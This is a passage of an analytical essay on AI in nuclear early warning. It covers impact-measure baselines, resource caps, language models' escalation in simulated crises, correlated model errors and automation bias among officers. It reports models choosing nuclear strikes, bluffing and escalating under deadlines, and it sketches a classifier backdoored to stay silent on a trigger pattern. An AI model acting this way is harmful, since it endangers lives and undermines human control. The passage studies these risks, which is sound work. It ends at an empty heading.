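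The researchers who developed impact measures knew that doing nothing can be dangerous. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that stops while carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car that will crash on a winding road if the driver does nothing. If that crash is the baseline, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) consider safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control an unsolved problem, and argue that researchers must find them before using impact measures in such tasks. Researchers still use the stepwise baseline, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025).

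Amodei and colleagues suggest replacing the null action with a policy known to be safe, even if it performs poorly. For a car, this might mean slowing down and pulling over. But the classifier has no equivalent, because "no attack" is dangerous in wartime and "attack" is dangerous in peacetime. A "cannot tell" answer might work if it passed the decision to someone else. A heavily penalised classifier would then always output "cannot tell", and the outcome would depend on that person's judgment.

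Another option is to compare the world with one in which nobody switched the AI on. In that world, a human officer at the choke point would probably have judged the alarm. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* discusses a similar case, where a human would send a message if the AI were off, and concludes that the AI would then have a reason to imitate the human perfectly and do nothing more. This baseline is defensible for the classifier, since it makes things no worse than before. But under a heavy penalty, the classifier would copy the officer's mistakes too, so there would be little reason to install it.

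A lighter penalty would let the classifier improve on the officer. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who gradually reduces the penalty may jump from an AI that does nothing to one that behaves unsafely. This is less of a problem for the classifier, because its threshold moves smoothly as λ changes, but reducing one kind of error still increases the other.

Work since 2025 has mostly improved how designers set and combine penalties. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several overseers score each possible action, and penalise actions whose scores differ from the baseline's. Their method adjusts the penalty as the system runs:

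λ(next) = λ(now) + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of harm that the designer will accept, and η is the size of each adjustment. The penalty grows after harmful actions and shrinks after harmless ones. Above a certain value of λ, the system provably always chooses the baseline. For the classifier with silence as its baseline, that value is 1/D, which is also where it stopped raising alarms in the calculation above.

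Overman and Bayati's safety guarantee assumes that the baseline never causes any loss, which is false for the classifier. If silence led to a missed attack, the rule would increase the penalty on raising alarms and make another miss more likely. They acknowledge that a baseline can be hard to specify, and that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes because it controls the rate of harm over many decisions.

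*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends AUP to situations that an agent can observe only in part, and makes low impact one of five ranked objectives, below truthfulness. A classifier built this way would presumably report an attack whenever it judged one likely, so it would not stay permanently silent. But its answer would have the same stakes as before, because the ranking does not affect how commanders respond to it.

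*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures the value of outcomes directly. It starts from the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent and compares this with an "orthogonal" value, which is roughly what the world would be worth if events had nothing to do with human preferences. An agent's performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the first value towards the second. By this standard, starting a nuclear war by mistake would be a catastrophe even if it took only one bit. The definition is better than empowerment for judging results, but a classifier cannot use it to determine whether a particular alarm is real.

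Evidence from realistic settings is still thin. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, partly because they require an agent to observe the state of the world. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a test of language-model agents that could do favours for one team at the expense of an absent one. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm in these cases from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. It also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, so some of the improvement came from helping less. Doing a little less is safe for an office assistant but may cause a warning system to miss an attack.

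### What caps still prevent

Resource caps are still useful, because a system with more time, memory and network access can plan, retry after a failure and look for other choke points. If each attempt to gain control of a position has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the system has a 63 percent chance of gaining at least one in 100 attempts. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studies why small language-model agents repeat failed actions, cautions that more persistent agents may do more damage than agents that get stuck, and therefore recommends keeping limits on the number of steps.

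Caps also make deliberate sabotage harder. A hostile classifier with no memory or network connection could not follow the news and wait for a crisis. But it could still give a false answer if its training had given it a rule such as "answer 'no attack' whenever this pattern appears in the satellite data". Following that rule might take much less than a second, and a cap on computation during use does not limit what the system learned during months of training.

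The case for resource caps is therefore strongest for systems that can act freely over long periods. Caps reduce the number of positions such a system can reach and the chance that it will carry out a harmful plan, but they do not reduce the stakes of a position its operators have given it.

If authority is itself a resource, as *How to Count AIs* implies, a cap could limit it too. This works where authority has a natural unit. For example, a bank that lets a program approve payments of only up to 10,000 dollars limits the direct loss from any one mistake. The authority to report an attack has no such unit. To tell how much of it the classifier has, the designer must analyse the classifier's position by working out what commanders will do with its answers.

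Limits on what an AI is authorised to do can also fail to prevent a wrong judgment. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and checked whether the models stayed within users' limits. The models caused unauthorised side effects in 15.2 percent of runs. The same kind of check would catch a classifier that detects attacks if it sent commands to a missile base, but it would not catch a false "attack" answer, because the classifier is authorised to give that answer.

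There is also a philosophical objection that a small act should not count as high-impact just because a large event follows. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* argues that if an AI serves an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits, and this tips a very close election, the act should count as low impact because many other small events could have done the same. That seems right for the breakfast, and perhaps for Schabowski, who could not have foreseen the crowds. But anyone who installs the classifier can predict what "attack" might lead to, because commanders are waiting for that answer and have instructions for responding to it.

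### Limits on the position

To reduce the stakes, a designer has to change what happens after the classifier answers. Anything that keeps commanders from firing on a false alarm would do this, however much computation the classifier uses.

The simplest change is to let the classifier advise but not act. Amodei and colleagues observe that systems which only make recommendations, such as speech systems, typically have limited potential to do harm. This is a reasonable generalisation, but it depends on how people use the advice. An officer with independent evidence may reject a false alarm, but if the officer passes on every answer, the stakes are as high as if the classifier acted by itself.

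*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking an AI to predict what would happen if its output had no influence, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. This removes one reason for the AI to use its answer to shape events. But if commanders read the prediction and act on it, an honest mistake is just as dangerous as it would be without that assumption.

A delay gives other evidence time to arrive. In 1983, ground radars could have exposed the false alarm within about ten minutes. When no new evidence is coming, waiting helps only if people use the time to think again. In a real attack, even a short wait may lead to the loss of lives or missiles.

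Commanders can also begin with a step they can undo. If the answer is "attack", they might wake the leadership and send crews to their posts without authorising a launch. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, lists several responses between allowing an action and blocking it, such as warning, narrowing the action's scope and requesting approval. The aim is to find the least disruptive response that prevents the harm. Relative reachability could help here because it favours steps that leave other options open. However, an enemy who sees forces preparing may not know that the step is reversible.

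An independent sensor, such as the second viewing angle that Petrov lacked, is probably the most valuable addition. But requiring two sensors to agree increases the risk of missing a real attack. If each independently detects 95 percent of real attacks, both will detect only about 90 percent of them.

| Limit on the position | False alarms that still get through | Remaining stakes (lives) | Cost in a real attack |
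|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 5,000,000 | None |
| An officer with other evidence must approve | 1 in 5 | 1,000,000 | The officer may reject a true alarm |
| Commanders begin with a reversible step | 1 in 4 | 1,250,000 | Some lost time |
| Commanders wait ten minutes for the radars | 1 in 10 | 500,000 | Ten lost minutes |
| An independent satellite must agree | 1 in 20 | 250,000 | More missed attacks |
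| A satellite with a shared fault must agree | 1 in 2 | 2,500,000 | More missed attacks |

If the officer, the reversible step, the radars and the independent satellite all failed independently, only one false alarm in 4,000 would get through, and the stakes would fall to 1,250 lives. Real safeguards are unlikely to be that independent. A reversible step, for example, helps only if someone later finds a reason to reverse it, and that reason may have to come from the same radars or satellite.

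## How language models decide in simulated nuclear crises

The warning classifier follows a rule that its designer can write as a formula. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answers in words, and nobody can predict from its design what it would recommend in a crisis. Researchers therefore place these models in invented crises and count their choices. The results already have some practical importance because the American government uses such models to plan scenarios and suggest courses of action, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025).

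*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises three early experiments from 2024. Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented nations, in which most models escalated and a few used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Shrivastava and colleagues got different decisions by rewording a prompt or running it again. Those models are long out of date, but the decisions of newer ones vary in much the same way.

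### A tournament between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated crises between two nuclear powers, each led by a language model. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army.

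Each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility, then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a score between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

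| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125) or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use (450) or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic strikes (850) or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself twice, so 7 percent is one case. At least one side crossed the second threshold in 20 of the 21 games. That count slightly overstates the use of nuclear weapons, because Payne's scale ranks a threat against cities above a limited strike. A model that only threatened cities would count as crossing the threshold, though this seems to have happened rarely.

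None of the models chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent. Their mildest action, pulling forces back to where they had started, made up 6.9 percent of their choices. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and wonders whether training makes escalation easier to learn than giving in. A simpler possible explanation is the game's scoring. The side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so a concession brought a player closer to defeat. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the players could not both come out ahead by settling, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev could in October 1962.

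### What changed under a deadline

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. The median of its highest action rose from 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which lies between threatening cities and issuing a final warning. Claude's wins fell from six in six open-ended games to two in six games with a deadline. Gemini won at most about a third of its games in each condition.

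In one game the two sides competed for mineral rights, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. Its written reasoning included the phrase "no future turn to recover", and it chose a limited nuclear strike and won. With a deadline like this, a side that is slowly losing is certain to lose unless it catches up in time, so the rules reward a gamble at the end. A human player who cared only about winning might have done the same.

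It is less clear whether the deadline itself caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening texts. In one, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and another included the phrase "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. He mentions that GPT-5.2 still held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario run without an enforced deadline. This supports the deadline as the cause, but those rounds were not among the nine open-ended games.

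The sample is also small. If GPT-5.2's six wins were distributed at random among its twelve games against other models, a split between open-ended and deadline games at least this uneven would occur about 6 percent of the time. The change in its escalation is less likely to be due to chance. It crossed the threshold of limited nuclear use in one of six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline, which would happen at random about 0.3 percent of the time.

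### Accidents that looked deliberate

Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything above it, the simulation might push the action one to three steps higher. The chance of this was 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The simulation told that model about the accident but showed its opponent only the more violent action. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

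Both of GPT-5.2's full-scale nuclear wars began with an accident. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the simulation turned both into attacks on cities. The 14 percent for GPT-5.2 in the table therefore reflects outcomes it did not choose. Only Gemini chose full-scale war, on turn 4 of a game in the first-strike scenario. But an accident of three steps could lead to full-scale war only because GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far. The same accident could not have turned a diplomatic protest into a nuclear war.

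No model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, although the models were prompted to consider doing so. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character rather than their circumstances.

The models' suspicion was partly reasonable. Going by Payne's rates, they acted well above their announced level about 105 times. Even if all 46 accidents were among those cases, more than half were deliberate, so an opponent who had to choose one explanation should have chosen intent. But a chance of up to about four in ten that the action was accidental is too large to ignore when the reply may be a nuclear strike, and a model that had already had an accident itself had evidence that accidents happen.

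### The same question five times

Single questions are less realistic than a long game, but researchers can ask far more of them. In a study by Jensen and colleagues, two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control, other countries' nuclear programmes and the decision to build a bomb. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying which country had to decide and adding sentences to the text. Eight models from American and Chinese developers each answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

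In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Nuclear threats and use together made up 8 percent of answers from ERNIE 4.5 and 23 percent from GLM-4.7, both Chinese models.

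When a model was given the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure was 42 percent. Commanders who asked such a model once would not know whether it would answer differently if asked again. A decisive judgment must be one that could have gone another way, and the judgments on prompts with mixed answers clearly could have, since asking again could produce a different answer. But a consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to give the same answer in all five runs, and it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

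In otherwise identical situations, the models chose nuclear options an average of 31 percent of the time when the prompt named North Korea as the country deciding and 10 percent when it named the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some threaten early use. They varied the deciding country, not the apparent attacker, so their results don't show whether a model would treat an alarm as more credible if the missiles appeared to come from North Korea.

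Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

The fixed options left out actions a careful officer might most want to take, such as asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Most of the alternatives the models proposed combined listed options or attached conditions to them.

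### The same question in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, changed only the language of the prompt. Nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest for a resource called oranium. Alpha had armed its nuclear weapons, while its rival had none and could not retaliate. Touchent told each model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each of three scenarios 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

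| Model | Launches when losing badly (English / Japanese) | Launches when tied (English / Japanese) | Launches when winning easily (English / Japanese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

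The other four models, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, launched in at least 79 percent of runs in every scenario, in both English and Japanese. Japanese prompts changed launch rates only for models that sometimes did not launch in English. Switching from English sometimes made a launch more likely. French and Portuguese prompts raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate in the winning position from 53 to 100 percent, and Portuguese prompts raised Opus's rate in the tied position from 0 to 30 percent.

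In a further test, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt in the winning position, Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80 and 7 percent. The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. The 93 percent is the least expected figure, because Sonnet had launched in 40 percent of the English runs without any instruction about reasoning. Telling it to do all its thinking in English more than doubled the rate, and an operator might add such an instruction without expecting it to affect anything.

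Touchent suggests that Japanese vocabulary carries more of the memory of the atomic bombings. When Sonnet was winning, its reasoning used words such as "civilians" or "moral cost" in 80 percent of Japanese runs and 43 percent of English ones. It launched in 1 of the 13 English runs with such words and 11 of the 17 without them. The words may accompany restraint without causing it, and Touchent compiled the list after looking at the answers. Gemini's Japanese reasoning mostly called the launch unnecessary without mentioning morality, so the explanation does not cover every case. Claude translated the prompts, which could have affected the comparison between languages but not the drop from 93 to 37 percent, because the prompt was in English both times.

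Both experiments tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. In English, these models launched in 53 to 100 percent of Touchent's runs, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of their answers in Jensen and colleagues' experiment. In Touchent's experiment they had to win a game against a defenceless opponent, while in Jensen and colleagues' they advised a real country in a scenario written by an expert. A launch rate depends on the task as well as the model, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is in general.

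### Instructions that reduce escalation

Wording can make models more aggressive, but it can also calm them down. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's wargame, in which one model plays eight nations for 14 simulated days and each action raises or lowers an escalation score. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain, and they ran each variant ten times.

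| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | Less than 1 point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to balance objectives against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

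With the instruction about de-escalation, the average number of nuclear actions per nation in each game fell from 0.08 to zero. The nations still escalated over the 14 days, but they ended at an escalation score of about 6.5 instead of 11.1.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model is weak evidence for that conclusion. The remedies are easy to apply and probably worth using for a planning tool that is too quick to suggest force, but they would be less suitable for judging an alarm. The wargame treats escalation as the only error. An instruction to think about de-escalation would probably make a model slower to report any attack, including a real one, so it would shift the reporting threshold without making the model better at distinguishing real attacks from false alarms. A low temperature makes a model repeat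 its most likely answer, so a model that wrongly called a particular false alarm an attack 60 percent of the time might then do so every time.

### Games, commands and human players

An obvious objection to these experiments is that they are games, and Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A model may treat a board game as a board game, as people do when they destroy a friend's armies. The launch rates, whether high or low, are therefore weak evidence of what a model would advise in a real crisis. Touchent chose the format because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. A refusal would not be safe at a choke point, however, because giving no answer also has consequences.

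People escalate too. If the witnesses are right, Savitsky called for a nuclear torpedo after a few hours of heat and explosions. Neither Touchent nor Jensen and colleagues tested human players on the same questions. Payne compares his models with history, which contains no nuclear war between great powers, but he points out that this record may make people look more restrained than they are, since we can study only the crises that everyone survived. Lamparth's experiment included human experts but offered no nuclear options.

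A model also has no body, so it would not suffer from the heat on B-59 or from Harald Jäger's long shift. But time pressure described in its prompt could still affect its decisions. GPT-5.2's choices changed as the last turn approached, though it presumably felt no dread.

Newer models may do better or worse. Payne expected new versions to soon replace the ones he tested, and they have. The three studies from 2026 include three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, but each version faced a different task, so nobody can tell from them whether Sonnet became more cautious.

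### Judging an alarm or winning a war

In these studies, a model decides what a leader or adviser should do, usually after being told what is going on. None of them gives a model sensor readings and has it judge whether an attack is real, which is the decision Petrov faced.

Telling a model to win, removing any chance of retaliation or setting a deadline mainly affects its threshold for reporting an attack, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well it would judge the probability of one. A model that launches in every run of Touchent's game might still be excellent at recognising a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds, while a model that never recommends a launch might believe every false alarm.

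Payne's first-strike scenario comes closest to Petrov's problem. The prompt said that intelligence agencies reported "with high confidence" that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack, and that the side that struck first would probably survive. Gemini accepted the report and was at full-scale war by turn 4. Claude first pulled its forces back, reasoning that another part of its briefing rated the intelligence as only moderate, with significant gaps, and that acting on a mistake could start the war it feared. Petrov had similar doubts about a system he knew to be "raw". But the scenario never established whether the report was true, so neither model was right or wrong about it. Claude later won the game by gradually escalating.

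The accidents in the tournament are relevant too, because the models had to explain a surprising event with little evidence. But they knew the attack had happened and had to judge only whether the other side had meant it.

The most relevant result is probably that the models' answers changed between runs and with the language they reasoned in. If a model this inconsistent judged alarms, it would add random errors to the sensors' errors. We don't know whether models are as inconsistent when they read radar data instead of political scenarios. To test this directly, researchers would have to show them alarms whose true causes are known, and count false alarms and misses separately.

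### Models that make the same mistake

Asking a model the same question several times and taking a majority vote makes its judgment more consistent, but makes it more accurate only if the model is usually right. Suppose that a model misreads a certain kind of false alarm as an attack 60 percent of the time. A majority of five copies would be wrong 68 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 copies about 98 percent of the time.

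Copies of a model can also reinforce each other's tendencies when they are on opposite sides. When Claude played against itself in Payne's tournament, the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and was over by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. If two hostile countries bought the same model, its tendency to escalate or hold back would affect decisions on both sides.

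Different language models often make the same mistakes, so using several helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On the Helm leaderboard, they compared 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure for 349 models was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even when they had neither in common. More accurate models may therefore share a larger proportion of their mistakes, even though they make fewer.

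Two models can fail on the same questions, and when they do, they can also choose the same wrong answer. For a yes-or-no question such as whether to attack, only the first kind of overlap matters, because two wrong models always give the same answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. If each model had independently failed half the time, the chance of all 37 failing on a given question would be about 1 in 137 billion. Some questions are harder than others, and the answer key may be wrong for a few, but a backup is supposed to help with hard cases.

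Forecasting real events is closer to judging an alarm. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, because an unlikely outcome makes every sensible forecaster err in the same direction. The human range also comes from other work, so the gap between models and humans may be smaller than it looks.

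In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. A majority vote of 15 models with independent errors would have reached about 95 percent even if each model were right only 70 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

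The same weakness affects a model that checks another's work. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, so shared error may not explain every case. Still, if one model wrongly rejected an applicant, the next was more likely to do the same.

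All of this evidence comes from exams, forecasts and CVs, so the size of the overlap could be quite different for satellite data. But any common cause of error would weaken a panel of models just as it would have weakened a vote on B-59. One advantage of identical copies over a panel of officers is that, once someone finds a fault, an engineer can correct it in every copy at once.

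## People who approve or overrule a machine's judgment

Governments that use AI in their nuclear forces usually promise that a person will make the final decision. That promise is worth less if the person learns about an attack only from a model that has already filtered, ranked and summarised the evidence. The person can still overrule the model, but may have no reason to. The model's judgment then settles the outcome, and the choke point has moved from the person to the model.

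### From the sensor to the leader

A warning passes through several people before it reaches a leader. A model could help each of them, but anything it leaves out may never reach the people further along.

| Step | What a model might do | What the next person may no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Pick out flashes of heat that could be launches | The flashes it discarded |
| Warning centre | Merge satellite and radar data into one labelled track | Disagreements between the sensors |
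| Intelligence staff | Estimate whether an enemy is preparing to attack | Reports it ranked as unimportant |
| Commanders | Draft a list of possible responses | Responses missing from the list |
| Leader's advisers | Condense the briefing to a page | Doubts that people lower down expressed |

An officer who reviews only the alarms that a model forwards can catch its false alarms but not its misses. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the chances that the model and the officer miss a real attack that reaches them, *f*₁ the chance that the model forwards a harmless event, and *f*₂ the chance that the officer then confirms it:

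P(attack missed) = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂

P(harmless event confirmed) = *f*₁ × *f*₂

Suppose the model misses 2 percent of attacks and the officer wrongly dismisses 3 percent of those it forwards. Together they miss 4.9 percent, more than the model would alone, but the officer reduces false alarms. If the model forwards 1 harmless event in 100 and the officer confirms a tenth of those, only 1 harmless event in 1,000 is confirmed as an attack. An officer who has grown used to agreeing with the model and confirms nine-tenths of them lets through 9 in 1,000. The American officers who cancelled the training-tape alert of 1979 avoided this problem because they could still look at the raw satellite data.

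A summary can mislead even an officer who thinks carefully about it. Suppose a model reports a 50 percent chance of attack, and that figure already includes a tenfold increase in the odds because of political tension. An officer who doesn't know this may apply the same increase again and arrive at 91 percent.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression, and its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983. A leader who treated the program's output as independent evidence would have been counting the officials' existing beliefs twice.

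Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) reports concerns that the people who select targets with AI have too little time and autonomy to assess its recommendations. An officer who reviews 40 targets in an eight-hour shift has 12 minutes for each. If a faster system produces 400, the officer has 72 seconds for each, which may be enough to read a recommendation but probably not to check it.

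### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, is well known from aviation and medicine, but few experiments have tested it in military decisions. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

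In most rounds, a supposed team member then recommended an answer, and the participant could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also varied at random whether the advice was correct.

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers 23 percent of the time. After AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

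These figures measure how much people relied on advice, but not how often that reliance was a mistake, because they include switches from wrong answers to right ones. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by following advice, so some of what looks like automation bias may have been sensible.

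Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. Only about half of these rounds contained wrong advice, so the estimated chance of following wrong advice when given it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group.

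The cadets also responded more sensibly than the public to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answers almost twice as often when it was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public.

Military training may explain why cadets and the public differed in how often they followed wrong advice, but the groups differed in other ways too. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public, so they had more reason to trust their own judgment. The difference in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, so skill alone is less likely to explain it.

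People can also make the opposite error and reject reliable advice from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them, or about 519 rounds. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count rounds in which the AI agreed with someone who was already right and had nothing to change.

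Neither experiment tested errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Both also used advice that was often wrong, whereas a warning system would rarely be wrong. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The 8 percent rate among cadets may therefore underestimate the rate among officers who have watched a system perform well for years.

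### The *Vincennes* and the Patriots

In July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress. This slightly overstates what Aegis did. Its data were largely correct, but the crew had to infer from them that the aircraft was civilian. The navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported that it was descending and had a military code.

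During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system mistook the aircraft for enemy missiles. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Established practice made it worse by favouring the automated settings.

The crew of the *Vincennes* would probably not have shot down the airliner if they had relied on the machine's data, whereas the Patriot operators relied on the machine and three people died. But telling operators to trust their own judgment would not have prevented the *Vincennes* shootdown, because the crew already believed they were under attack.

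When a person and a machine disagree, which is more likely to be right depends on how accurate each is in the conditions at hand. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy on a yes-or-no question and *q* the person's, and assume that their errors are independent. Across all their disagreements:

P(machine is right | they disagree) = *a*(1 − *q*) / [*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q*]

| Situation | Machine's accuracy | Person's accuracy | Chance that the machine is right when they disagree |
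|---|---|---|---|
| Both working normally | 95% | 80% | 83% |
| Person under severe stress | 95% | 60% | 93% |
| Machine in unfamiliar conditions | 60% | 80% | 27% |

The figures are illustrative, but the middle row resembles the *Vincennes* and the bottom row the Patriots. An operator doesn't know during an engagement which row applies, and a label such as "civilian" or "missile" doesn't help. Showing the evidence behind the label, such as whether the aircraft is climbing, gives the operator something to check.

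The Patriot accidents also show that the people who trust a machine too much may be its operators' superiors. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell people to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers. An operator who leaves a system on automatic may be following orders, in which case whoever chose that setting made the important judgment months earlier.

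### Should officers depart from procedure?

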